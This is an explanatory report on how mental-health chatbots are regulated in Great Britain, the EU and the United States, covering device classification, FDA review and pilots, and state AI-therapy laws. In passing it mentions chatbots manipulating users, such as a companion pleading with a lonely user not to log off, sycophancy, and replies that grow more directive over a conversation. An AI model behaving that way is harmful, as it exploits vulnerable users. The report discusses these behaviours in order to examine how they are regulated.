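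A chatbot can have a medical purpose even if its maker mentions only "low mood" and names no illness, provided the product appears to be for people who have a diagnosis or whose symptoms are severe enough to be clinically relevant. The MHRA looks for signs of this in the promotional material and considers whether an NHS service uses or recommends the product. Another sign is that the product uses a standard questionnaire, such as the nine-question PHQ-9 for depression, and lets people continue whatever their score.

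A maker can keep a product from being classed as a medical device by limiting it to *sub-clinical* problems, meaning those too mild to count as part of a diagnosable condition. The MHRA accepts this for an app that helps with poor sleep, provided nothing else about the app contradicts the limit. The same app would have a medical purpose if its maker claimed that better sleep prevents depression. A stress app for people with epilepsy would also have a medical purpose, because its users already have a diagnosed condition.

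The test of functionality is easier to apply. Software has low functionality if it only stores information, passes it on unchanged, displays fixed content or does sums that a typical user can easily check. It has high functionality if it personalises its output, responds interactively, makes calculations that users cannot easily check, or uses AI. MHRA lists an AI coach, companion or therapist as high functionality. A scripted chatbot would probably also be high, since MHRA counts even simple exercises as interactive, such as one in which users write a distressing thought on a leaf and watch it float down a river. Software with both a medical purpose and high functionality is a medical device.

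A device's risk class determines who checks it. Great Britain still uses classification rules derived from a 1993 EU directive, under which most mental-health software falls into class I, the lowest. The maker certifies a class I device itself and registers it with the MHRA. Software that allows direct diagnosis falls into class IIa and needs approval from an outside body. For products the public uses without a clinician, the MHRA thinks even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put the product in class IIa. An app that guides people through CBT exercises could therefore be class I, but might move to class IIa if it also told them they probably had moderate depression.

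Northern Ireland follows EU device law, which limits how much Britain's lighter rules help app makers. MHRA points out that many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, so a device sold through them has to satisfy both British and EU rules. The British rules are also due to change, and the government has not finished the new text on classifying software. MHRA is continuing its work on digital mental health until autumn 2028 with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS.

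### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device similarly but adds prediction and prognosis to the list of medical purposes. The main guidance on software is MDCG 2019-11, which the Medical Device Coordination Group, a group of national regulators, revised in 2025. To count as a device, software must do more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it. An LLM that writes personal replies easily meets that condition.

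Rule 11 of the Regulation then sets the class. Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. All other software is in class I. The MHRA, which explains the EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland, concludes that almost all mental-health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa. *Regulation of Digital Mental Health Technologies*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, notes that devices in these higher classes need review by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

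An app that suggests the next exercise or advises someone to see a doctor informs decisions about treatment. This weakens any argument by its maker that the chatbot belongs in class I because it delivers therapy and does not provide information for a decision, although the wording of Rule 11 gives that argument some support.

It is harder to say whether class IIa is high enough. A wrong decision about a suicidal user can end in death, which on a literal reading points to class III. MDCG 2019-11 considers how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information influences the decision. A maker could therefore argue for class IIa if it limited the app to milder problems and directed people in crisis to human help. But an app that assessed how depressed someone was and adjusted its treatment accordingly might come under Rule 22, which puts therapeutic devices in class III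 if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. If more than one rule applies, the strictest prevails.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 builds on this classification by treating a device's AI as *high-risk* if the device needs a notified body's review. High-risk AI is subject to duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This rule covers class IIa chatbots but not class I chatbots. A voice app that infers emotions from the sound of a user's voice can be high-risk even if it isn't a device, because the Act separately lists emotion recognition from biometric data.

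As adopted, the Act applied its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A maker should confirm the date in the Act's current consolidated text before planning around it.

Other parts of the Act apply whether or not a chatbot is a device. Since 2 August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that does this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so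 a maker can breach them without intending harm.

The Act's preamble allows lawful psychological treatment, so the bans should not cover ordinary CBT. They could plausibly cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off. They less clearly cover sycophancy, because agreeing with someone is not obviously a manipulative technique, even when it does harm.

### The example app under three claims

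The table applies if the maker of the example app changes only the claim, not the software, all the app's marketing matches the claim, and the app gives no diagnosis. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

| Claim | United States | Great Britain | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports wellbeing" | Probably a general wellness product, if the app counts as low risk | Not a device if limited to sub-clinical problems | Probably not a device | Not high-risk as a device |
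| "Helps manage low mood" | Unclear | Device, class I, unless limited to sub-clinical low mood | Probably a device, at least class IIa | High-risk if it is a class IIa device or above |
| "Treats depression" | Device under FDA oversight | Device, class I | Device, at least class IIa | High-risk |

The AI Act's transparency rule and its bans on manipulation apply to all three versions.

This maker would find it hard to sustain the wellbeing claim because it built the app for adults with low mood. It would have to rewrite the sign-up questions and advertisements as well as the slogan. In Britain, it would also have to ensure that NHS services were not recommending the app.

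The claim about low mood is the hardest to classify in the United States. Low mood is not a disease name, but it is also missing from FDA's list of wellness claims, and managing it sounds similar to mitigating depression. The maker could compare the app to the "skill of the day" software that FDA chooses not to regulate, but that software only helps patients keep up their coping skills, whereas an LLM can hold open-ended conversations. Changing the claim to "may help living well with depression" might not solve the problem either, because FDA's examples involve sleep, diet, exercise and relaxation, not talking therapy.

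In Great Britain, the maker of an app that claims to treat depression can still self-certify it, even though this is the strongest of the three claims. The British rules raise the class of software that diagnoses, but not of software that provides talking therapy. In the EU, even the milder claim about low mood would probably require a notified body. The FDA would expect to oversee an app that claims to treat depression, and the next section describes its review.

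### Disclaimers and actual use

The app would give the woman who wrote about her missed deadline the same reply under all three claims, which is the main criticism of deciding a product's status by its intended purpose. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, argues that LLMs regularly function as mental health tools however their developers label them, and that many developers deliberately present their chatbots as wellness, lifestyle or companionship products to avoid device regulation. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained to FDA that many companion and wellness apps are unregulated. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots whether or not their makers market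 them for health.

Defenders of the present approach think it is fair to regulate a product according to what its maker claims it does. An opinion piece in Reason (2025) accepts a higher standard for apps marketed as treatments for conditions such as depression. It argues that chatbots whose makers don't claim they diagnose, treat or cure a condition are wellness apps, and can be therapeutic without providing what FDA considers treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition.

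Regulators do not let a disclaimer override other evidence of what a product is for. The MHRA recommends checking how typical users understand a product and monitoring how they actually use it. It also expects a manufacturer that wants to stay outside device law to make sure that nobody is using the product for a medical purpose. In the United States, a product's design can count as evidence of intent. An app that introduces itself as a therapist and sets a course of treatment would therefore get little protection from a disclaimer. These rules work best against makers who contradict themselves, and much less well when a maker's marketing consistently promises only wellbeing or company but users privately treat the chatbot as a therapist.

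Defenders are probably right about what the law says, and a rule based only on actual use would also have problems, because people write about their troubles in diaries and search engines too. But under the current rules, a maker can benefit from knowing less about its users. An app that measures depression to find people who need more help looks more like a device than an app that doesn't measure it. A wellness claim reduces the maker's legal duties but doesn't change how unwell its users are, so the hazard log for the example app should be the same under all three claims.

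### Why general-purpose chatbots usually fall outside

MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, though widely used for mental health support, do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. This is because of their intended purpose, as their makers do not offer them as treatments. Usage policies can reinforce this position. Law360 reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's updated policy prohibited people from using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence.

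Under the MHRA's test, any chatbot that generates its replies with AI has high functionality, so ChatGPT avoids device status in Britain only because it has no medical purpose. Advertising it as a treatment for anxiety could make it a device, even if the software stayed the same. Such advertising can also get makers into trouble under other laws. In August 2025, for example, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into companies that market chatbots as mental health tools.

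FDA acknowledged in a 2025 briefing that general-purpose models may not be medical devices themselves, but a therapy app built on one is a device if it claims to treat depression, whichever model it uses. The app's maker then has to show that the app is safe and effective, even though another company controls the model and can change it.

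## The route through the US Food and Drug Administration

GAO confirmed that FDA had still authorised no chatbot for mental-health care in November 2026, so a maker that wants to say its chatbot treats depression has no authorised example to follow. According to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, but none for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices that did not use AI, and these typically require a prescription.

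### Two routes and a designation

The route depends mainly on whether something similar is already on the market. If so, the maker files a *premarket notification*, usually called a 510(k) after a section of the device law. The maker picks a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question.

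*De Novo* classification is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predicate. The maker has to show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. If FDA agrees, it creates a new category with safety requirements that later products must also meet. Those products can use the first one as their predicate. FDA did this in 2017 for reSET, a prescription app that delivers CBT for substance use disorder. A year later, FDA cleared the same company's app for opioid use disorder through a 510(k).

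The maker of a CBT chatbot could try to name an app like reSET as its predicate. But reSET's lessons are scripted, so FDA never had to consider whether the software might write something harmful when it reviewed apps of this kind. De Novo therefore seems the more likely route for the first LLM therapist. If FDA judged the risk too high for De Novo, the maker would need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

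*Breakthrough designation* gives a device's maker more contact with FDA staff and priority in the review queue, but the device must still go through one of the ordinary routes and meet the same standard of evidence. FDA grants it to devices that may treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. GAO reports that two companies advertise an FDA designation, apparently this one, that allows faster review of their chatbots for narrow medical uses, and warns that it does not guarantee authorisation. Because FDA grants the designation before reviewing the full evidence, a buyer who sees it advertised can conclude only that FDA finds the idea promising.

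### What FDA's advisers made of an AI therapist

On 6 November 2025 FDA took the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice it does not have to follow. The 11 members included three psychiatrists and a psychologist. The chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, explained at the start that the meeting was about devices intended for mental health conditions and not about broadly available AI platforms, according to FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025).

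FDA gave its advisory committee a hypothetical device and then changed it step by step. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the first version as an LLM that imitates conversation with a human therapist. A doctor prescribes it to a patient with major depression, who is often tearful as the stresses in their life increase. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software, and will use the device alone at home. It is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

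The official summary of the meeting is measured in tone, but Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that panel members seemed shocked by the agency's questions and were at times lost for words.

The committee saw a benefit in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. It wanted a health professional to evaluate the patient fully before the patient used the app, and to look for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition. It also wanted the professional and the patient to agree in advance what to do if the symptoms got worse. Members suggested that the app include a single-tap button for reaching more help, including emergency services where appropriate, and automatic reminders of what the device is for and how long to use it.

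The committee wanted developers to choose outcome measures that suit the condition and the patients, and to recruit participants who resemble real patients. It said the analysis should count harmful events and false negatives, which are cases the device misses. Members also doubted that a waiting list makes a good comparison group. Nobody yet understands well how engagement with such a device relates to symptoms and outcomes, so they did not assume that more use means more benefit. After release, developers should keep collecting the same kinds of data, make information about the patient's use available to the prescriber, and watch for the product drifting away from its intended use.

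Members wanted the label to make clear what the system is for, what its limits are, who may prescribe it and that it is not a human therapist. They also wanted it to include crisis information, warnings about overuse, privacy details and an explanation of how the maker showed that the device works. Several wanted it to name the underlying model.

Many of these safeguards depend on the prescriber, and FDA's next three versions of the device have none. In the first, the maker sells the device over the counter to people already diagnosed with major depression. In the second, the device diagnoses and treats depression by itself. In the third, it covers several conditions related to sadness, for people who may have no diagnosis and have simply been feeling sad. By then, no doctor has checked for other causes, agreed a crisis plan or received any data.

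FDA's summary covers all three versions in a single discussion, so it does not show exactly which step worried the committee most. Members were more worried about the device treating moderate to severe depression than mild symptoms. They wanted it to have a way to confirm that the user had a diagnosis. They thought trials might have to show that a device working alone does as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run good, long trials. The risks they named included self-harm and an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last version is closest to the example app, which also serves people with low mood and has no clinician, though the app does not diagnose.

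For the final change, FDA asked about users aged 21 or under, whom its device rules class as children or adolescents. The committee asked for large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, input from child psychiatrists, and a design specific to each age group. It also mentioned limits on screen time and special training for prescribers. The committee thought the device could help young people whose parents resist the idea of therapy, but it also wanted to educate families about the device, which is hard to do if a teenager is using it without their parents' support.

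Committee members also worried about privacy. Law360 reported that they asked whether the chatbot company or the medical provider would keep the conversations. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, thought it "absolutely incorrect" to leave the conversations with technology companies, whose incentives differ from those of medicine.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

Nine months later, on 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and a maker cannot rely on it to predict what evidence FDA will accept. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA began its policy on AI devices in general with a similar paper in 2019, and that key guidance came only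 years after a 2021 action plan. In the meantime, policy emerged from individual decisions. If that happens again, other makers may learn more from the first chatbot that FDA authorises than from the discussion paper.

FDA sketches a way to rate risk on two axes. The first is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of future heart disease, which directs nobody, with an instruction to seek emergency care.

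FDA has not placed any therapy chatbot on these axes. The example app does several things, and on a plain reading they belong in different places:

| Function of the example app | What it does | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how CBT works | Informs | Usually little harm |
| Chooses an exercise for an upsetting thought | Directs the user | Little harm for most users, severe harm if the thought is suicidal or delusional |
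| Decides whether to ask about suicide and offer crisis help | Directs the user, or fails to | Possibly death |

One could argue for a stricter classification. The first two steps assume that the software provides information and a person then decides what to do. In talking therapy, however, the conversation is the treatment, and no clinician reviews the app's reply before it affects the user. On that reading, the app acts autonomously whenever it conducts an exercise, and a cautious maker would plan its evidence for the last row of the table.

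A chatbot can also move along the first axis during a conversation. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA asks about chatbots that become more directive over many turns. This happened to the man who thought his neighbours were signalling to each other. The app began by sympathising with him and ended by advising him whom to confide in. FDA acknowledges in the paper that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive reply does not make it less directive, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts this in its comments.

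FDA also asks whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. It asks about both missed cases and false alarms when software decides who needs urgent care. Missing a suicidal user is the worse error, but sending users who are sad but not at risk to an emergency department would also do harm.

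Covington points out that the grid does not settle whether a function is a device, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The maker of the example app could carefully place every function on the grid and still not know whether it needed a trial.

### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

FDA is considering an approach to review before sale that it calls competency-based, loosely modelled on how doctors train, qualify and practise under supervision. The first part, *benchmarking*, uses reusable tests, without patients, to assess areas such as the device's clinical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour. The second, *clinical confirmation*, checks the device against real or realistic use. Lenz lists the options for this second part as tests on past patients' data, "shadow deployment", conversations with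 standardised patients, clinicians' judgement of the outputs, and prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study.

Not all of these methods suit a therapy chatbot. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic but its output does not affect anyone's care. This works for software that reads scans because the software's output does not change the scan. In therapy, what the patient writes next depends on the last reply, so shadow deployment can test a chatbot's single replies but not a whole conversation. Past transcripts have the same limitation. Standardised patients, who are people playing a set role, can respond to the chatbot, but they cannot get better or worse.

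Lenz doubts that the approach is as new as its name suggests, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She says the paper doesn't address the more basic question of how a maker should define acceptable performance for a device whose outputs vary. Unlike a calculation, which has a known right answer, a reply to someone who feels like a burden to her family can be worded in many acceptable ways and some dangerous ones. The maker has to specify the difference before it can set a meaningful pass mark.

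The underlying model's developer may also be unwilling to show a therapy start-up how the model works. FDA suggests a voluntary *foundation model device master file*, in which the developer would send confidential information directly to FDA. The maker of a therapy app could then refer to that information in its own application, with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing the information would not authorise the model for any use, and the app's maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

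A file also describes a model at one moment, and the developer may update the model a week later. FDA therefore asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates, through contracts or technical controls. For changes that a maker can foresee, it mentions *predetermined change control plans*, in which FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and to how the maker will test them, so the maker doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. Such a plan is harder to write for changes that another company decides on.

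### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples and checking for declining performance.

Rare harms lend this idea some support, because no ordinary trial can rule them out. If 300 people use a chatbot in a trial and none becomes psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That would be about 1,000 people in an app with 100,000 users. But users bear this uncertainty, because later monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened to somebody, and only if someone notices and reports it.

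Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. A maker would be unwise to rely on the question and plan a thin application.

### What the public comments asked for

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, since the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This is hard to dispute for a chatbot that people use alone, because no clinician is involved. Who should be responsible is an open question when a clinician supervises a chatbot and both miss the same problem.

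The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two makers could place similar devices differently. It fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around a category instead of reducing risk. It also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it, and gives the example of a tool that gathers information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment. The example is fair, but it includes an appointment with a clinician, which many users of mental-health chatbots do not have.

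The Chamber would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, because the word implies human-like ability. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. US states license doctors, while FDA regulates devices, and a competency test modelled on medical licensing blurs that division.

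### TEMPO: treating patients before authorisation

The discussion paper only asks about accepting less certainty in exchange for monitoring, but FDA has already begun trying something similar on a small scale. Under the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) scheme, described in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected makers may offer certain unauthorised devices to patients while FDA refrains from enforcing some of its rules.

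The pilot is tied to ACCESS, a ten-year payment experiment in Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. ACCESS makes recurring payments to organisations for managing a patient's chronic condition and ties them to results rather than the number of appointments. One of its four clinical areas covers depression and anxiety.

To qualify for TEMPO, a maker must be based in the United States and have a finished or nearly finished device for a condition that ACCESS covers. Patients must use the device alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and the device must not present a potential for serious risk to their health, safety or welfare. FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each clinical area. The example app would not qualify, because no clinician supervises its users. A maker that qualifies may use the exemption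 only within ACCESS, and needs authorisation to offer the device for the same purpose elsewhere.

The rules that FDA may decline to enforce include the requirement to obtain authorisation before sale and the special permission that some studies of unauthorised devices need. They may also include FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics-board review. FDA settles the exact list with each maker, and generally still expects makers to register their devices and run a compliant quality system.

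In return, FDA suggests that candidates submit evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help patients, along with goals for patient outcomes and a plan for analysing them. During the pilot, a maker would report harmful events, new risks and its progress periodically, for example every six months. FDA expects participants to use the data they collect in an eventual application for authorisation.

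### Limbic's voice therapist

Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the first AI-led mental-health product in TEMPO. Limbic already supplies health services in Britain and a dozen US states with tools for tasks such as patient intake and triage, and has class IIa device certification in the UK. Its new service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice to give scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone to Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. It works on a landline, so older people without a smartphone or reliable internet can use it.

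Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over. Limbic set up its own medical group to provide this oversight, so a clinician remains responsible for every patient. According to its chief executive, Ross Harper, the company gave FDA more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Most of the public information comes from Harper, and the pilot's results will be much better evidence than his description of it.

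The payment model gives Limbic a reason to keep patients well, since the company is paid by results, but also a reason to use clinicians' time sparingly. Harper says that ACCESS pays rather low rates, and that AI lets the company treat many more patients than its supply of clinicians would otherwise allow. The amount of supervision each patient gets will depend on how many patients each clinician has, which the published account does not state.

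### The objection and FDA's answer

One objection to TEMPO is that patients use a device before anyone has shown FDA that it is safe and effective, and possibly without the consent rules that protect people in research. Before the pilot, Public Citizen told the 2025 committee that FDA had recently cleared other digital devices after limited review or despite emerging concerns, citing a computer game for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

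FDA has not published a direct reply, but the conditions of the pilot serve as one. The pilot is small and excludes devices with a potential for serious risk, a clinician supervises the treatment, and makers have to report harm. Without these devices, many patients would get no therapy, or would turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician monitors and whose maker does not have to report to FDA.

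This answer is reasonable for something like a blood-pressure app, but weaker for depression, which carries a risk of suicide. It is hard to see how an AI that delivers therapy for depression could have no potential for serious risk, so FDA must be counting on the clinicians to reduce that risk. In Limbic's case, whether they can depends on whether the alerts catch indirect signs, like those of the woman with the missed deadline, and whether someone is free to act on them. The consent problem is easier to solve, since a maker can ask for informed consent and an ethics review whether or not FDA enforces the rules.

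## US state laws on AI therapy and suicide-risk protocols

FDA decides whether a chatbot may be sold as a medical device, but states decide who may practise therapy, and since 2025 several have used that power to restrict AI. State rules can conflict with FDA's. FDA's pilot accepts AI therapy supervised by a clinician, as Limbic's is, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids licensed therapists to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even under supervision, and makes no exception for products FDA has authorised.

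In *U.S. states are all over the map*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that 36 states introduced more than 70 chatbot bills in the first three months of 2026.

### Four legal models

Illinois law prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition very broad, since almost any app for low mood is meant to improve it. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not to detect emotions or mental states. Read literally, this restriction could stop a therapist from using software that flags suicidal messages.

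The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and from calling it a therapist, counsellor or doctor. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional mental health care if a person did it. The second ban probably does not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI built it for any topic. The bill's self-help exception protects only advertisements and statements about self-help products, and does not clearly protect a system that breaks the second ban.

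According to LexBlog (2026), Tennessee's law prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from telling the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. The law bans only that claim, so a company can still offer an AI system for low mood if it doesn't make the claim.

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative AI that holds the kind of conversation a person would have in confidence with a therapist. It applies if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, so a disclaimer does not exempt a product. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The company may not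 sell users' messages or health information, or use their messages to choose which outside products to advertise to them. It may share health information with a contractor that needs it to run the chatbot, on terms modelled on federal health-privacy rules.

### The 2026 laws and the disputed count of bans

Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont broadly follow Illinois. Morrison Foerster summarises Maine's law as a ban on offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) uses almost the same wording as Illinois's law but omits "improve" from the definition of therapy. It also exempts approved research and AI tools that the FDA has reviewed and cleared, so a chatbot could be lawful in Rhode Island but unlawful in Illinois.

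The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) allows FDA-authorised products if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them and reviews the service. Its ban may have a gap, because it defines mental health services as those delivered through both therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions. A therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that talks with users but makes no such determinations.

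Colorado's law is closer to Tennessee's, at least for companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) shows that the bill began with an Illinois-style ban on offering psychotherapy, but the enacted version, its *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), does not contain the ban. Therapists may not let an AI communicate therapeutically with clients unless the therapist takes part live. Companies may not present an AI in its advertising, interface or outputs as psychotherapy, as equivalent to a licensed professional, or as confidential in the way a therapist is. Because this rule covers outputs, a single reply in which the model calls itself the user's therapist could break the law.

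Colorado exempts self-help and wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and that clearly disclose they are no substitute for clinical care. It also exempts products that the FDA has authorised for behavioural health, but only if they meet the same two conditions. This is odd because a company usually seeks FDA authorisation so that it can say its product treats a disorder.

These differences explain why published counts disagree. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) counts Illinois, Nevada and the five states above that legislated in 2026. In July, Lopopolo described only Illinois and Nevada as having banned the practice outright. If a ban means that a company may not offer AI therapy without a licensed human, five states have one under their statutes: Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont.

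Tennessee and Colorado bring the total to seven, but their laws restrict what companies may claim, not what they may offer. A count that includes them should also include Idaho and Nebraska. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a similar law in Idaho, and Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska forbids conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

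The table includes three laws on companion chatbots, explained below.

| Law | What it restricts or requires | In force | Penalty or liability | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy only by licensed professionals | 1 August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | No therapeutic claims or purpose-built systems | 1 July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
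| Utah | Disclosure, data and advertising rules | 7 May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation, $5,000 for defying an order | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Tennessee | No claim to be a qualified professional | 1 July 2026 | Civil liability | Includes private lawsuits |
| Colorado | No claim to provide psychotherapy; limits on therapists | 12 August 2026 | Consumer-protection penalties; professional discipline | Attorney general and district attorneys; licensing boards |
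| Maine | Therapy only by licensed professionals | July 2026 | Unfair trade practice | Attorney general |
| Rhode Island, therapy | Therapy only by licensed professionals | 22 June 2026 | Set out only for breaches of confidentiality | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates |
| Vermont | Mental health services only by professionals or in approved research | 17 June 2026 | Consumer-protection penalties and damages | Attorney general; private lawsuits |
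| New York, companions | Crisis referral and reminders | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
| California, companions | Crisis protocol, reports, rules for minors | 1 January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Private lawsuits |
| Rhode Island, companions | Crisis referral, reminders, reports | 1 January 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |

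Some published effective dates are unreliable. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives January 2027 for Rhode Island's therapy law, but that law took effect on passage; the companion law is the one that takes effect in January. For Maine, the article gives 29 July 2026, while Orrick gives 14 July.

### Utah's safety-policy defence

A company that follows Utah's disclosure and data rules could still face an accusation of practising therapy without a licence. Utah therefore offers an *affirmative defence*, which means that the company can avoid liability if it proves certain facts. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* reproduces the conditions, which amount to five steps:

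1. **Write a safety policy.** It must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limits, and describe 15 kinds of procedure. These include involving licensed therapists in development, testing before release and regularly afterwards, identifying foreseeable harms, letting users report harmful conversations, and responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The policy must also cover privacy, discrimination and regular objective reviews, and explain how the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.
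2. **Keep records of development.** They must describe the underlying models, the training data, compliance with federal health-privacy rules, how the company collects and shares data, and its continuing work on accuracy, fairness and safety.
3. **File the policy.** It goes to the state's Division of Professional Licensing, not to the consumer-protection division that enforces the other rules. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) sets a fee of $400.
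4. **Follow the policy.** The company must have been complying with all of it at the time of the alleged violation.
5. **Prove it.** If the state brings a case, the company has to demonstrate each of these points.

The testing requirement is the hardest to meet. Tests must ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. There is no agreed figure for the risk of ordinary therapy, so a company would have to choose a comparison and defend it. Most of what the other requirements call for should already be in a well-kept hazard log.

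The defence applies only when the state alleges unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law. It doesn't prevent an injured user from suing for negligence or protect a company from a fine for selling users' messages. Filing a policy doesn't mean it has been approved, and according to the form, an inadequate policy may not qualify for the defence. An overly ambitious policy is also risky, since a company that promises a human response within five minutes may lose the defence if a response takes ten.

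### Companion laws and the duty to respond to suicidal statements

The Illinois and Nevada acts regulate who may offer therapy but don't specify what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide. Laws on companion chatbots do, and New York's was the first. It applies to AI that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service. At the start of a session and every three hours, the chatbot must also remind users that it isn't human.

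California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, has a broader definition. It covers AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It leaves out bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, as well as some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers. Its main duties are:

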